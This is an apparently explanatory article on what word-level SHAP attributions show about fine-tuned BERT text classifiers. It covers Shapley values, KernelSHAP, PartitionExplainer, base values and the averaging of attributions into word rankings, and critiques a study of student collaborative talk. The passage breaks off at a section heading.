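# What word-level SHAP attributions can and cannot show about a fine-tuned BERT text classifier

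## The classifier, the Shapley value and how SHAP credits words

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or real and fake job advertisements. Many classifiers are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model whose standard size has about 110 million adjustable numbers. Nobody can tell by reading those numbers why a particular review was classified as positive. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining such a result after the classifier has produced it. It credits each word with a share of the classifier's output, called an attribution, which is positive if the word pushed the output up and negative if the word pushed it down.

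Researchers often average SHAP attributions over many texts, rank the words, and treat the ranking as a description of what the classifier relies on. People disagree about how well the attributions support that interpretation, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a single attribution measures. Each attribution estimates a Shapley value, a quantity introduced in game theory in 1953, using approximations that make it feasible to compute for long texts.

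### From a text to a class probability

Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google published BERT in 2019. They trained it on a large body of unlabelled text by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. The pretrained model captures a good deal about how words go together, but it has no output for a class such as "positive review". To fine-tune it as a classifier, a researcher adds a small classification layer on top of BERT, with one output per class, and continues the training on texts that people have labelled. After each batch of texts, the training program compares the outputs with the labels and adjusts the weights, usually throughout the whole network, to reduce the error. In *BERT meets Shapley* (2021), Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model on 87,428 English tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral, and the result classified 66.6% of tweets correctly.

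Before BERT processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words, punctuation marks and pieces of rarer words. The usual lower-case English vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and the tokenizer builds any word outside it from fragments, so "film" is one token and "underfunded" is three. The tokenizer also adds a special marker at the start of the text and another at the end. In the standard-size model, each token then becomes a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers in turn update each token's list using all the others, so by the last layer the numbers for "good" are different in "not good" and "very good".

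The classification layer takes the final numbers for the start marker and computes one raw score per class. The softmax function turns the raw scores z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Each class probability lies between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of the K classes sum to 1. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. Programmers also call the raw scores logits. This causes little confusion with two classes, because the difference between the two raw scores is exactly the log-odds. In *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a worked example from the SHAP software library, one film review gets a probability of 0.076 for negative and 0.924 for positive, which gives logits of −2.50 and +2.50.

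An attribution always concerns one class. With two classes, the choice of class hardly matters, because whatever a word adds to the probability of "positive" it subtracts from the probability of "negative". The choice matters with three or more classes because a word's credits on the probability scale, which sum to zero across the classes, can be divided very unevenly among them.

### Dividing the output among the words

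Lloyd Shapley's *A Value for n-person Games* (1953) addresses how players who cooperate should divide a joint payoff, given what each possible group of them would have earned by itself. The amount a player adds on joining depends on who joined earlier, so Shapley gives each player the average of that amount over every order in which the players could join.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied this idea to single predictions of a classifier in 2010. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then showed that six existing explanation methods all fitted one additive form, and that the Shapley value is the only solution of that form with certain desirable properties. They named the result SHAP. For a text, the players are the tokens and the payoff is the classifier's output for one class when it receives only some of them. Written out for token i among n tokens:

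φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every subset S of the other tokens, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and v(S) is the output when the classifier gets only the tokens in S. The second bracket is the change in output when token i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the tokens can be added where exactly the tokens in S come before i.

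An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a classifier gives the following probabilities of "positive" for the text "truly great film" and its parts.

| Words shown | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| great | 0.80 |
| film | 0.52 |
| truly | 0.55 |
| great, film | 0.84 |
| great, truly | 0.90 |
| film, truly | 0.57 |
| all three | 0.95 |

Three words can join in six orders. In each order, every word's entry is the rise in probability at the moment it joins.

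| Order of joining | great | truly | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| great, film, truly | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| great, truly, film | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| film, great, truly | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| film, truly, great | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| truly, great, film | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| truly, film, great | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| **Average** | **0.338** | **0.078** | **0.033** |

The formula gives the same numbers with less writing. For "great" it is 0.30/3 + 0.32/6 + 0.35/6 + 0.38/3 = 0.338.

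The Shapley value of 0.078 for "truly" is the sum of three parts. The word adds 0.05 by itself. Together with "great" it adds a further 0.05 that neither word adds alone, and each of the two gets half of this, or 0.025. Another 0.01 appears only when all three words are present, and each word gets a third of it, or about 0.003. Somewhat over a third of the credit for "truly" therefore depends on the other words, and "truly" would get a different value in a text without "great".

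Four properties single out this way of dividing from all others:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference between the output for the full text and the output with nothing shown. Here, before rounding, they sum to 0.45, which is 0.95 − 0.50.
- Symmetry: two tokens that add the same amount to every subset get the same value.
- Null player: a token that never changes the output gets zero.
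- Additivity: if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each token's value is the sum of its values in the two separate games. For a classifier that averages the outputs of two models, the SHAP values are therefore the averages of the two models' SHAP values.

Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different list, with consistency in place of symmetry and additivity. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a token adds at least as much as before in every context, the token's attribution must not fall. Their uniqueness theorem holds for a given way of turning "these tokens only" into an input for the model, so it determines how to divide the payoffs but not what the payoffs are.

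SHAP requires a way to represent missing inputs, whether the data is a table or a sentence. BERT needs a token in every position, so the software usually replaces each hidden token with BERT's mask token, the placeholder from its original training. In SHAP's example, "I like this movie." has a positive logit of 5.16, which drops to 0.60 when "like this" is masked. Using a different placeholder can change the SHAP values, as can using probabilities instead of logits.

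### KernelSHAP

Three words have eight subsets, and n tokens have 2ⁿ. Computing exact Shapley values for one thirty-token text would take over a billion runs of the classifier, and *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) gives thirty tokens as an example of a length at which exact computation is already infeasible. A hundred-token review has about 10³⁰ subsets. Every SHAP value for a text of ordinary length is therefore an estimate.

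KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, turns the estimation into a regression. It draws a sample of subsets, runs the classifier on each, and fits a formula in which every token contributes a fixed amount when shown and nothing when hidden:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if token i is visible and 0 if it is not. The fitted amounts are the attributions. For them to be Shapley values, the regression must give each subset that shows s of the n tokens the weight (n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s)), where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten tokens, a subset that shows one token has a weight of 0.1, and a subset that shows five has a weight of about 0.0014, a seventieth as much. The weight is infinite for the empty subset and the full text, so in practice the formula must match those two outputs exactly. If the regression includes every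 subset, the attributions are the exact Shapley values.

A small case from another library, shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, shows what comes out. The text is "I really loved this amazing film", the classifier is DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT) after fine-tuning on film reviews, and KernelSHAP has a budget of 50 runs for 64 subsets. "Amazing" gets 0.156, "loved" 0.147, "really" 0.137, "I" 0.043, "film" 0.008 and "this" −0.019. Together they make 0.472, the sentiment score of the full sentence measured from its fully masked version. On longer texts the sample covers a vanishing fraction of the subsets. SHAP's rule of thumb is 2n + 2,048 of them, or 2,248 for a hundred tokens. (Zafar and colleagues print the rule with 2 to the power n in place of 2n. That must be a slip, since anyone who could afford so many runs would have no need to sample.)

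### PartitionExplainer

For a BERT-type classifier, the SHAP library normally uses a different algorithm, PartitionExplainer. It skips most subsets and hides only whole stretches of text, first large ones and then smaller ones inside them.

The software starts by building a tree over the tokens, repeatedly joining two neighbouring tokens or groups until one group covers the whole text. A scoring rule favours neighbours that belong to the same word or have no punctuation between them (Burton and Al Moubayed, 2023, *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models*). The rule doesn't depend on what the groups mean or what the classifier does with them. When Burton and Al Moubayed pasted rows of a table into a text, hiding one group changed a film's runtime from 98 minutes to 8.

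A Chinese programmer's debugging notes, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, include the printout of a run on DistilBERT with the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The source is only a blog post, but its printed numbers are consistent with each other and can be checked by hand. The tree first joins "what a", "great movie", "if you" and "have no". It then forms "what a great movie" and "if you have no taste", adds the punctuation marks, and finally joins the two halves of the sentence.

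The classifier runs four times. The probability of "positive" is 0.334 (logit −0.69) with every token masked, 0.9998 (logit 8.78) with the full text visible, 0.9998 (logit 8.45) with only "What a great movie!" visible, and 0.046 (logit −3.03) with only "if you have no taste." visible. Each half's credit is the average change in the logit from showing that half, measured once with the other half hidden and once with it visible. Showing "if you have no taste." changes the logit by −2.34 when the other half is hidden and by +0.33 when it is visible, so its credit is −1.00. The same calculation gives "What a great movie!" a credit of +10.47. The two credits sum to 9.47, the difference between the full-text logit and the fully masked logit, as efficiency requires.

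The procedure then repeats inside each half, again with the surroundings hidden and with them visible. Each level of the tree has about twice as many groups as the level above, and SHAP measures each group in twice as many contexts, so the number of runs grows about fourfold per level. A balanced tree takes roughly n² runs, whereas exact Shapley values need 2ⁿ. An older copy of the code, SHAP's *_partition.py*, has a default limit of 500 runs and uses them first where the output changed most. It estimates n(n − 1) runs for a balanced tree, or 9,900 for a hundred tokens.

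Most reviews are therefore too long for the algorithm to score every token separately. When it stops, the software divides the credit of each unsplit group equally among its tokens. In the printout, "great movie" was not split, so "great" and "movie" both show 3.894. A reader could easily conclude that the classifier treats "movie" as high praise. The six tokens of "if you have no taste.", including the full stop, each show −0.167.

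In SHAP's sentiment example, the display at least marks such groups. The label "0.016 / 9" over "am willing to put up with a lot." means that nine tokens together get a credit of 0.016. The same review contains "good" twice. On the logit scale, one occurrence gets its own credit of 1.422, while the other is in the group "it is to good", whose four tokens share 1.448 equally, or 0.362 each. This is often harmless when reading a single text, and SHAP's *Partition explainer* page defends leaving credit on groups for text because crediting a contiguous chunk makes sense. It matters more when someone separates the tokens from their phrases and averages their credits over a corpus.

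Even with an unlimited budget, PartitionExplainer computes recursive Owen values, which differ slightly from Shapley values. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* also calls them Winter values. An Owen value averages a word's contributions over only the orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. If the tree for "truly great film" groups "great" and "film" first, this excludes the two of the six orders in the table that put "truly" between them. Averaging over the remaining four gives 0.3375 for "great", 0.080 for "truly" and 0.0325 for "film", compared with Shapley values of 0.338, 0.078 and 0.033.

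The difference is tiny here. According to the SHAP documentation, it vanishes for linear models. Leaving a group unsplit has a much larger effect. If the run ended after the first split, "great film" would hold 0.37 as a unit, and "film" would show 0.185 instead of its Shapley value of 0.033. It is harder to say how much the choice of tree matters for BERT in general. Working on images, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) argue in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that the usefulness of Owen values depends critically on how the features are grouped. Despite these differences, people call the output of both algorithms "SHAP values".

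### From word pieces to words

Both algorithms usually assign values to tokens, but readers want values for words. The standard solution is to add the values of a word's tokens, as *C-SHAP* (Menzio, Fersini and Paris, 2025) does when explaining a finance version of BERT. In SHAP's film review, "underfunded" and the comma after it form a group of four tokens with a total value of −0.016, split equally among them. Three of the tokens belong to the word, so the word gets −0.012.

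One can also hide whole words from the start. TransSHAP, which Kokalj and colleagues proposed in 2021 to make KernelSHAP work with BERT, alters the text word by word before tokenizing it, so there are no pieces to add up. The result can differ from the sum of the pieces' values. If "great" and "film" were two pieces of one word, for example, their separate Shapley values would add up to 0.372, while a single player "great film" would get 0.370.

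On real text, the choice of unit can change the scores by more than the third decimal place. Menzio and colleagues examined a Federal Reserve sentence about widening interest rate differentials, which their classifier labelled positive. When tokens were scored separately, "interest" got 0.024 and "rate" got −0.006, although the two words form one term. When the software was set to hide and show the term as a whole and to keep it together in the tree, each word got 0.012.

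### The base value

Under efficiency, the attributions are measured from a starting point, φ₀ in the regression formula, which the SHAP software calls the base value. Many writers, including Menzio and colleagues and the Chinese programmer, describe it as the model's average output over the dataset. The programmer's printout shows that the base value of −0.691 came from a string of eleven mask tokens, but the programmer calls it the average score of the whole dataset.

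The mistake is understandable, because Lundberg and Lee defined the base value as the expected output when one knows none of the features. For tabular data, SHAP estimates this by filling in missing columns with values from a background dataset, using a hundred rows by default, and averaging the outputs. For text, it uses mask tokens instead, as Burton and Al Moubayed describe. According to SHAP's documentation, the text masker returns a single sample, with "no expectation averaging". So unless a researcher has built an alternative, the base value for a text is the classifier's output for that text with all its tokens masked.

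In SHAP's sentiment example, the base value for "positive" is 0.437 for one review and 0.461 for the next, with the same model and settings. A dataset average would be the same for both. The masked versions of the reviews differ because the software replaces each hidden token with one placeholder, so reviews of different lengths become different strings of placeholders.

In the review with a base value of 0.437, the words together raise the classifier's output by 0.487, to 0.924. This rise is measured from a row of placeholders, so it doesn't show how the review compares with a typical one. Nor does the base value estimate the proportion of reviews that are positive. The attributions also don't depend on whether the classifier was right. The review complains of "cheap cardboard sets" and "stilted dialogues", and a human reader would hardly call it positive, but the base value and the SHAP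 values still add up to the classifier's 0.924.

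## How SHAP values are averaged into a ranked list of words

A SHAP value belongs to one token in one text. To describe how a word such as "but" or "hypothesis" affects a classifier's output in general, a researcher collects its SHAP values from every occurrence, combines them into a single number and ranks the words by that number. The calculation can keep or ignore the sign of each value, and it may or may not favor frequent words. These choices produce quite different rankings from the same SHAP values.

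### Signed and absolute means

Suppose that a word w occurs m times in the texts under study, and that φⱼₖ is the SHAP value of its j-th occurrence for class k. The two common averages are the mean SHAP value, M, and the mean absolute SHAP value, A:

Mₖ(w) = (φ₁ₖ + φ₂ₖ + … + φₘₖ) / m

Aₖ(w) = (|φ₁ₖ| + |φ₂ₖ| + … + |φₘₖ|) / m

A positive M means that the word raised the output for class k on average. A measures how far the word moved the output on average, regardless of direction. A is never smaller than the absolute value of M, and equals it only if the word moved the output in the same direction every time. The average increase per occurrence is (A + M) / 2, and the average decrease per occurrence is (A − M) / 2.

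Researchers can choose whether to divide by m, the number of times the word occurs. In *TopEx*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023) add up the absolute SHAP values of all a word's occurrences and multiply the total by a weight that the researcher sets. A weight of 1 leaves the plain total, which they call the traditional way. A weight of 1/m gives the mean absolute SHAP value, which removes the effect of word frequency. They used the 1/m weight to compare a compressed RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) with GPT-2.

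Ranking words by total absolute SHAP value can give a very different order from ranking them by the mean. In an invented example, "the" occurs 300 times with an absolute value of 0.01 each time, and "dreadful" occurs twice with 0.40 each time. "The" ranks higher by total (3.0 against 0.8), but "dreadful" ranks higher by mean (0.40 against 0.01). In a real example on SHAP's *text plot* page, the token "a" ranks high in a chart of totals over ten film reviews, partly because it is so common. The page then replaces the total with the largest absolute value a token reaches in any review, to show how much the choice of summary matters.

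The mean has the opposite weakness, since a word that occurred once can outrank a word that occurred hundreds of times. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) describes the same problem with averaging per occurrence for Anchors, another explanation method, which picks out words that are enough to determine a prediction.

### What the average hides

In the first review of SHAP's film-review example, which the previous section examined, "but" raises the probability of "positive" by 0.055. In the second review, the first "but" lowers it by 0.114. The signed mean is about −0.03 and the absolute mean is about 0.085. A signed list would therefore show "but" as mildly negative, and an unsigned list would show it as fairly influential with no direction, so neither would show that the word had opposite effects in the two reviews.

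The word "but" seems to push the prediction away from the sentiment of whatever came before it, although three sentences are weak evidence for a rule. In the first review, it follows "I tried to like this, I really did" and introduces a comparison whose parts all have small positive values. In the second, it follows praise, in "competently handled but there is nothing that really blows you away". In a third review, on the *text plot* page, "But" follows the complaint "Many of the jokes fall flat" and gets 2.49 on the logit scale, more than any other part of that review.

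Another "but" appears in the second film review, in the phrase "which is clever but hardly profound". On the probability scale, PartitionExplainer left it in a group of four tokens with a joint credit of 0.009, so its equal share is about 0.002. Although the software never measured this "but" by itself, it counts as a full occurrence, which changes the signed mean to −0.019 and lowers the absolute mean by about a third, to 0.057. On the logit scale, the algorithm split it off, and the three values are 0.76, −1.739 and 0.096, with a signed mean of −0.29 and an absolute mean of 0.87.

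Long groups can distort the averages more. One review on the *text plot* page contains an unsplit passage of 82 tokens with a joint credit of 1.306, which is divided equally in the summary charts, so each token gets 0.016. The passage praises "insightful" students who see through their "pathetic" teachers, and both adjectives enter the averages with the same small positive value.

Even when each SHAP value is sound, averaging a word's values can hide differences between groups of sentences. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, computed each word's mean absolute value, signed mean and number of occurrences for two classifiers that flag biased sentences in news. For one classifier, "illegal" averaged 0.349 in correctly flagged sentences and 0.140 in wrongly flagged ones. An average pooled over both groups would fall between these values, at a point that depends on the sample.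 Ghosh sampled up to 100 sentences of each kind, which gave 100 correctly flagged, 37 wrongly flagged and 100 correctly unflagged sentences for this classifier.

A few people with very large SHAP values can pull a feature up a ranking based on mean absolute value. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from tabular personal data, using a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third for this reason, with a mean of 0.73, but were among the three most influential features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%.

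The researchers then showed seven experienced users three other rankings alongside the usual one: by range, by range without the extreme 5% at each end, and by how often a feature is in the top three. As the researchers had hoped, the users became less sure that they understood the model, but several worried about the extra time. The study is small and doesn't concern text. The problem should still carry over, but text adds a complication because a word's mean covers only the places where the word occurs. Zeros therefore don't dilute it as they do the mean for capital gains, which covers every row in the table, including the many where the value is zero.

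### Coloured text, bar charts, sorted lists and heat maps

The display closest to the raw SHAP values is the text itself with coloured shading. In SHAP's version, red passages raise the output, blue passages lower it, and a strip above the text shows by how much. Blue in a display for "joy" means that the passage lowered the probability of joy, but doesn't show which other class gained. SHAP uses a shared colour scale when a user plots several texts together, but the same deep red may represent different amounts in texts plotted separately.

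Researchers mostly use bar charts to summarize SHAP values across a whole corpus. SHAP's *bar plot* shows ten bars by default, whose lengths are mean absolute SHAP values. Users can request signed means instead, but the software still orders the bars by size regardless of direction. Readers of an unsigned chart can easily assume that every word on it is a sign of the class. However, the leading words in Ghosh's list for the false alarms include "said" (0.130), "tuesday" (0.113) and "could" (0.109), which all pushed the prediction away from "biased".

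This mistake appears in *An Improved Quantum Software Challenges Classification Approach using Transfer Learning* (2025), which fine-tunes BERT to sort forum questions about quantum software into six categories. It presents mean absolute SHAP values as stacked bars, with one colour per category. The longest bar, at about 1.05, belongs to "programmer", and its largest segments are for "learning" and "conceptual". The study infers that discussions involving programmers often centre on education or concepts. Unsigned bars can't support this inference, because the "learning" segment would look the same if "programmer" strongly lowered the probability of that category.

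A list sorted by signed mean avoids that problem, with the words that push hardest toward the class at one end and those that push hardest away from it at the other. But a word with strong effects in both directions, like "but", can average out near zero and land in the middle of the list, among words that never had any effect. A chart sorted this way also shows only one end of the list if it keeps the limit of ten bars.

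A heat map can show many classes at once, usually with classes as rows, words as columns and colour for the averages. The colours may instead show each word's rank within a class, in which case the same shade can represent very different averages in different rows. The study of student talk below has a heat map of this kind.

The studies also use different colour codes. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026), a comparison of sentiment classifiers, follows SHAP in using red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones. Ghosh does the same, so red there means "more biased", whereas in a film-review display it means "more favourable". The quantum-software study uses red for the category "learning" in its bar chart and for upward pushes in its plots of single questions. The student-talk study's tables show negative values in red, the reverse of SHAP's convention, and its heat map uses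 green for positive and orange for negative.

### A study of student talk

Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova (2025), in *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP*, wanted to know which words a BERT classifier uses when it labels an utterance, and whether teachers could make sense of them. They used transcripts of students working in groups on a problem that involved calculating how wide a road must be for vehicles to drive on it safely. The students had a script of instructions for working together.

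They fine-tuned two models. One assigns each utterance to one of ten "social-cognitive" classes, and was trained on 3,644 utterances and tested on 912. The other assigns each utterance to one of three "affective" classes, and was trained on 1,222 utterances and tested on 306. Before training, they masked names, places, websites, devices and references to entertainment so that the models would learn from more meaningful words.

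The researchers made word lists for only three of the ten social-cognitive classes, those with an F1 score above 0.6. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of utterances given a label that are labeled correctly, with recall, the share of utterances belonging to a class that the classifier finds. The other seven classes scored between 0 and 0.452. The researchers kept all three affective classes, including "positive", which had 31 training utterances.

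| Class | Training / test utterances | F1 | Five highest-ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building shared understanding | 978 / 245 | 0.624 | compare 0.81, therefore 0.69, radius 0.60, points 0.52, diagram 0.52 |
| Using scripting | 1,272 / 318 | 0.698 | derive 0.82, hypothesis 0.79, topics 0.71, relevant 0.64, researcher 0.62 |
| Regulating scripting | 687 / 172 | 0.624 | hypothesis −0.57, derive −0.57, compare −0.55, therefore −0.50, cancer −0.48 |
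| Neutral | 455 / 114 | 0.878 | huh −0.77, wah −0.75, uh −0.61, shit −0.59, nothing −0.46 |
| Negative | 736 / 184 | 0.914 | huh 0.78, wah 0.76, uh 0.62, shit 0.61, nothing 0.50 |
| Positive | 31 / 8 | 0.400 | hate −0.07, congratulations 0.07, great 0.06, together 0.06, nothing −0.05 |

Wong and colleagues computed SHAP values with PartitionExplainer, which the SHAP library selected automatically. They used the test utterances because attributions on the training data might reflect quirks that the models had memorised. For each class, they averaged each word's signed SHAP values, called the result avgSHAP, and listed the 20 words with the largest absolute avgSHAP. A word can therefore rank high because it lowers the model's score for a class on average, in which case its printed avgSHAP is negative.

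They stopped at 20 words, reasoning that the last value is then about half the first. This holds for "using scripting", where the values shrink from 0.82 to 0.40, but not for "neutral", where they shrink from −0.77 to −0.18.

The study reports no frequency filter and doesn't say how often any listed word occurred. The affective lists cover roughly 300 distinct tokens from 306 test utterances, so some are presumably rare, and a word that one student said once is ranked in the same way as a word that many students said repeatedly. The researchers also didn't join word pieces, so the Singaporean exclamation "walao" appears in the "neutral" list as "wal" (−0.25) and "ao" (−0.18), in 14th and 20th place. If the two pieces always occurred together, the whole word would score −0.43 and rank eighth.

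#### The words for each class

The list for "building shared understanding" includes many geometry terms, with "angle", "arc", "wheelbase", "curve", "width" and "triangle" further down. Only "exam" has a negative value. The list for "using scripting" continues with "descriptive", "solution", "contribute", "support" and "collaborate", and only "drive" has a negative value. No word appears in both lists.

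To see where the words came from, Wong and colleagues counted how often some of them appear in the problem and the instructions that the students had. "Radius" appears six times in the problem, "diagram" three times, "wheelbase" twice and "angle" once, and none of the four appears in the instructions. "Researcher", "contribute" and "support" each appear once in the instructions and never in the problem. "Solution" appears once in the problem and five times in the instructions. They conclude that the model could distinguish problem-solving terms from scripting terms and linked both to the right classes.

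The counts are a useful check, and most studies of this kind would probably benefit from one. But they cover only eight of the 40 listed words and leave out the two highest-ranked words in each list. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the model detects which of two documents the students are talking about.

"Regulating scripting" means organising the group around the instructions. In the list for this class, 18 of the 20 words are negative. The two positive entries are "02" and "ten", and the researchers see no meaningful connection between these numbers and the class. They suggest that students regulate their work in ordinary conversation, which may lack distinctive words.

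The "negative" list made the most sense to the researchers. They sort its words into bewilderment ("huh", "wah", "uh", "eh"), swearing ("shit", "god"), unwillingness ("nothing", "whatever", "stop") and difficulty ("impossible", "confusing", "confused"), and say this coherence gives them confidence in the model. For "positive", eight words have positive values: "congratulations", "great", "together", "all", "supportive", "most", "are" and "team". The researchers think these words adequately explain how the model recognised positive feeling. The evidence for this is weaker, because no average in the list exceeds 0.07 in size and the test set has eight positive utterances. A shift of 0.07 would rarely decide a prediction by itself, although some of the averages may include larger values from single utterances.

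#### The heat map and "alcohol"

For the heat map, Wong and colleagues used all ten social-cognitive classes and the three affective ones. Within each top-20 list, they labelled up to ten positive words P1 to P10 and up to ten negative words N1 to N10, from largest to smallest. A word gets a column only if it appears in at least half the classes, meaning five of the ten or two of the three. P1 is dark green, N1 is dark orange, and the shades get lighter as the rank falls. Because the shades show rank within each class, the darkest green stands for 0.78 in the "negative" row and 0.07 in the "positive" row.

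In the social-cognitive heat map, "comparing", "overall" and "alcohol" have positive values for "sense-making", "maintaining shared understanding" and "evaluating the solution". The first two words are plausible in these classes. "Alcohol" was surprising, so the researchers checked the dialogue and found that the students had discussed drinking and driving while working on a road for safe driving. The researchers judged the word reasonable in that conversation but not meaningful as a sign of a problem-solving class.

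They explain the word by suggesting that BERT may have associated alcohol with driving during pretraining. To test this, they compared the vectors for "alcoholic" and "driving" in spaCy, a different language tool, and got a cosine similarity of 0.272, which they interpreted as some relatedness. This is weak evidence about the fine-tuned BERT model, because they didn't compare that model's own vectors.

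The classes are a bigger reason for caution. "Maintaining shared understanding" had four test utterances and "evaluating the solution" had ten, and the model never assigned either label. SHAP computes values for every class, even those the model never predicts. A positive value for "alcohol" here means that the word raised the class's probability, but never enough to make it the highest.

Wong and colleagues conclude that a class can have a good F1 score without a reasonable explanation, as "regulating scripting" does. They think word lists of this kind probably won't help teachers improve their practice, but could keep them from relying too heavily on the model's labels. They also suspect that having to separate many classes makes a model reuse particular words. They propose using models that each handle fewer classes, and having BERT separate problem solving from scripting while teachers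 separate the two scripting classes.

### Why a word's values sum to zero across the classes

Some of the patterns in these lists follow from arithmetic. The class probabilities sum to 1 even for a partly masked text. Let pₖ(S) be the probability of class k when only the tokens in S are visible. Showing one more token i changes the K probabilities, but the changes cancel:

Σₖ ( pₖ(S ∪ {i}) − pₖ(S) ) = 1 − 1 = 0

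The Shapley formula adds up such changes over all subsets S with the same weights for every class, so the order of the two sums can be swapped:

Σₖ φᵢₖ = Σ_S weight(S) × Σₖ ( pₖ(S ∪ {i}) − pₖ(S) ) = 0

Since a word's SHAP values sum to zero across the classes at every occurrence, its signed means do too, provided that the averages for all classes use the same occurrences. This isn't true of absolute means. Estimated values and Owen values also sum to zero as long as the software uses the same masked texts and the same weights for every class.

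SHAP's *Emotion classification multiclass example* uses a BERT model with six emotions. In one text, "humiliated" gets 0.855 for sadness, −0.395 for joy, −0.199 for anger, −0.105 for surprise, −0.080 for fear and −0.076 for love, which sum to zero. When the same page explains log-odds instead of probabilities, the word's six values sum to about −18.2, because the log-odds of three or more classes don't add up to a constant.

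Wong and colleagues don't say which scale they used, but readers can work it out from their affective tables. Five words appear in all three lists.

| Word | Neutral | Negative | Positive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hate | −0.23 | 0.30 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| confusing | −0.19 | 0.23 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| oh | −0.32 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| nothing | −0.46 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| zero | −0.20 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.01 |

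Rounding three numbers to two decimals can shift their sum by up to 0.015, so all five are within that margin. The affective SHAP values almost certainly explain probabilities. Wong and colleagues don't make the following calculation, which uses the published numbers.

### What the zero sum does to the lists

The "neutral" and "negative" lists share 18 of their 20 words, always with opposite signs. Wong and colleagues suggest this may mean that the model treats neutral talk as the opposite of emotional talk. A simpler explanation is that each word's SHAP values sum to zero across the three classes. These words hardly change the probability of "positive", so whatever they add to "negative" comes almost entirely from "neutral". For example, "huh" has 0.78 for one and −0.77 for the other, which leaves about −0.01 for "positive". Any three-class model with one nearly unused class would produce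 two lists with opposite signs.

The strongest words all lower "neutral" and raise "negative". Arithmetic would also allow the reverse, but the model's starting point probably explains much of the pattern. "Huh" can lower the probability of "neutral" by 0.77 on average only if that probability averages at least 0.77 while "huh" is hidden. In those utterances, the model therefore leaned heavily toward "neutral" before it received the word, and no word could have raised "neutral" by much. The study doesn't report the base values, which would show whether this was true in general.

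"Congratulations" has a mean SHAP value of −0.19 for "neutral" and 0.07 for "positive", and it isn't in the "negative" list. For the three values to sum to zero, its mean for "negative" must be about 0.12, or between 0.11 and 0.13 allowing for rounding. That is too low for the "negative" list, which ends at 0.23. The highest-ranked word among those favouring "positive" therefore pushes the model more strongly toward "negative". Perhaps a student said it sarcastically, or the model learned little about a class with 31 training examples. Checking the corpus would show who said it and how often.

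The property also casts doubt on the main example of a class without a reasonable explanation. If the ten-class model's SHAP values are on the probability scale too, as seems likely, the values for "hypothesis", which has 0.79 for "using scripting", must sum to −0.79 across the other nine classes. "Regulating scripting" alone accounts for −0.57 of that. "Derive" and "compare" follow the same pattern. Twelve of the 18 words with negative values in the "regulating scripting" list have positive values in one of the other two published lists.

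So the list consists largely of words that favour other classes. Because the researchers ranked words by absolute value, these may have displaced words that favour "regulating scripting" but have means below about 0.32. A list of the 20 highest positive means might have looked more sensible, or just as odd. The researchers don't give one, so their evidence that the class lacks meaningful words is weaker than it appears.

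The heat map is affected in a similar way. The words in the heat map were chosen because they recur in many classes. A word with a large positive mean for one class must have negative means elsewhere, and those negative means alone may put it in several other top-20 lists. Some of the recurrence that Wong and colleagues attribute to the model reusing words is therefore unavoidable.

When SHAP values explain probabilities, the positive and negative values for each occurrence of a word cancel out across all classes. If a stacked bar of absolute values includes every class, exactly half its length therefore comes from negative values. If the quantum-software chart explains probabilities, negative values make up about 0.52 of the 1.05 for "programmer", and the colours don't distinguish them from the positive ones.

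Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) object more generally to computing Shapley values one class at a time, because this ignores how the class probabilities relate to one another. In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, they instead assign each feature a shift of the whole probability distribution, measured in logarithms of ratios between classes. With three classes, one coordinate can compare "neutral" with "negative", and a second can compare those two together with "positive". They prove that their measure is the only one that satisfies adapted versions of linearity, symmetry and efficiency, and illustrate it on flower measurements.

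A simpler remedy is to print each listed word's signed mean for every class in a single row, with the word's number of occurrences beside it. In the student-talk study, the row for "congratulations" would have shown signed means of −0.19, 0.12 and 0.07.

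## The view that the ranking describes what the classifier relies on

Many researchers present a word ranking as a description of what their classifier relies on. *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, for example, reports that SHAP "confirmed that meaningful words" such as "excellent", "captivating" and "boring" contributed to its transformers' predictions about film reviews. The study did not test this further, and the charts it labels as SHAP are for two other kinds of model.

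Defenders of this view have a stronger argument if they define "rely" modestly: a classifier relies on a word to the extent that the word's presence changes the output. They then have to show that SHAP divides those changes fairly among the words, and that the words it ranks highest do change the output.

### The argument from the properties

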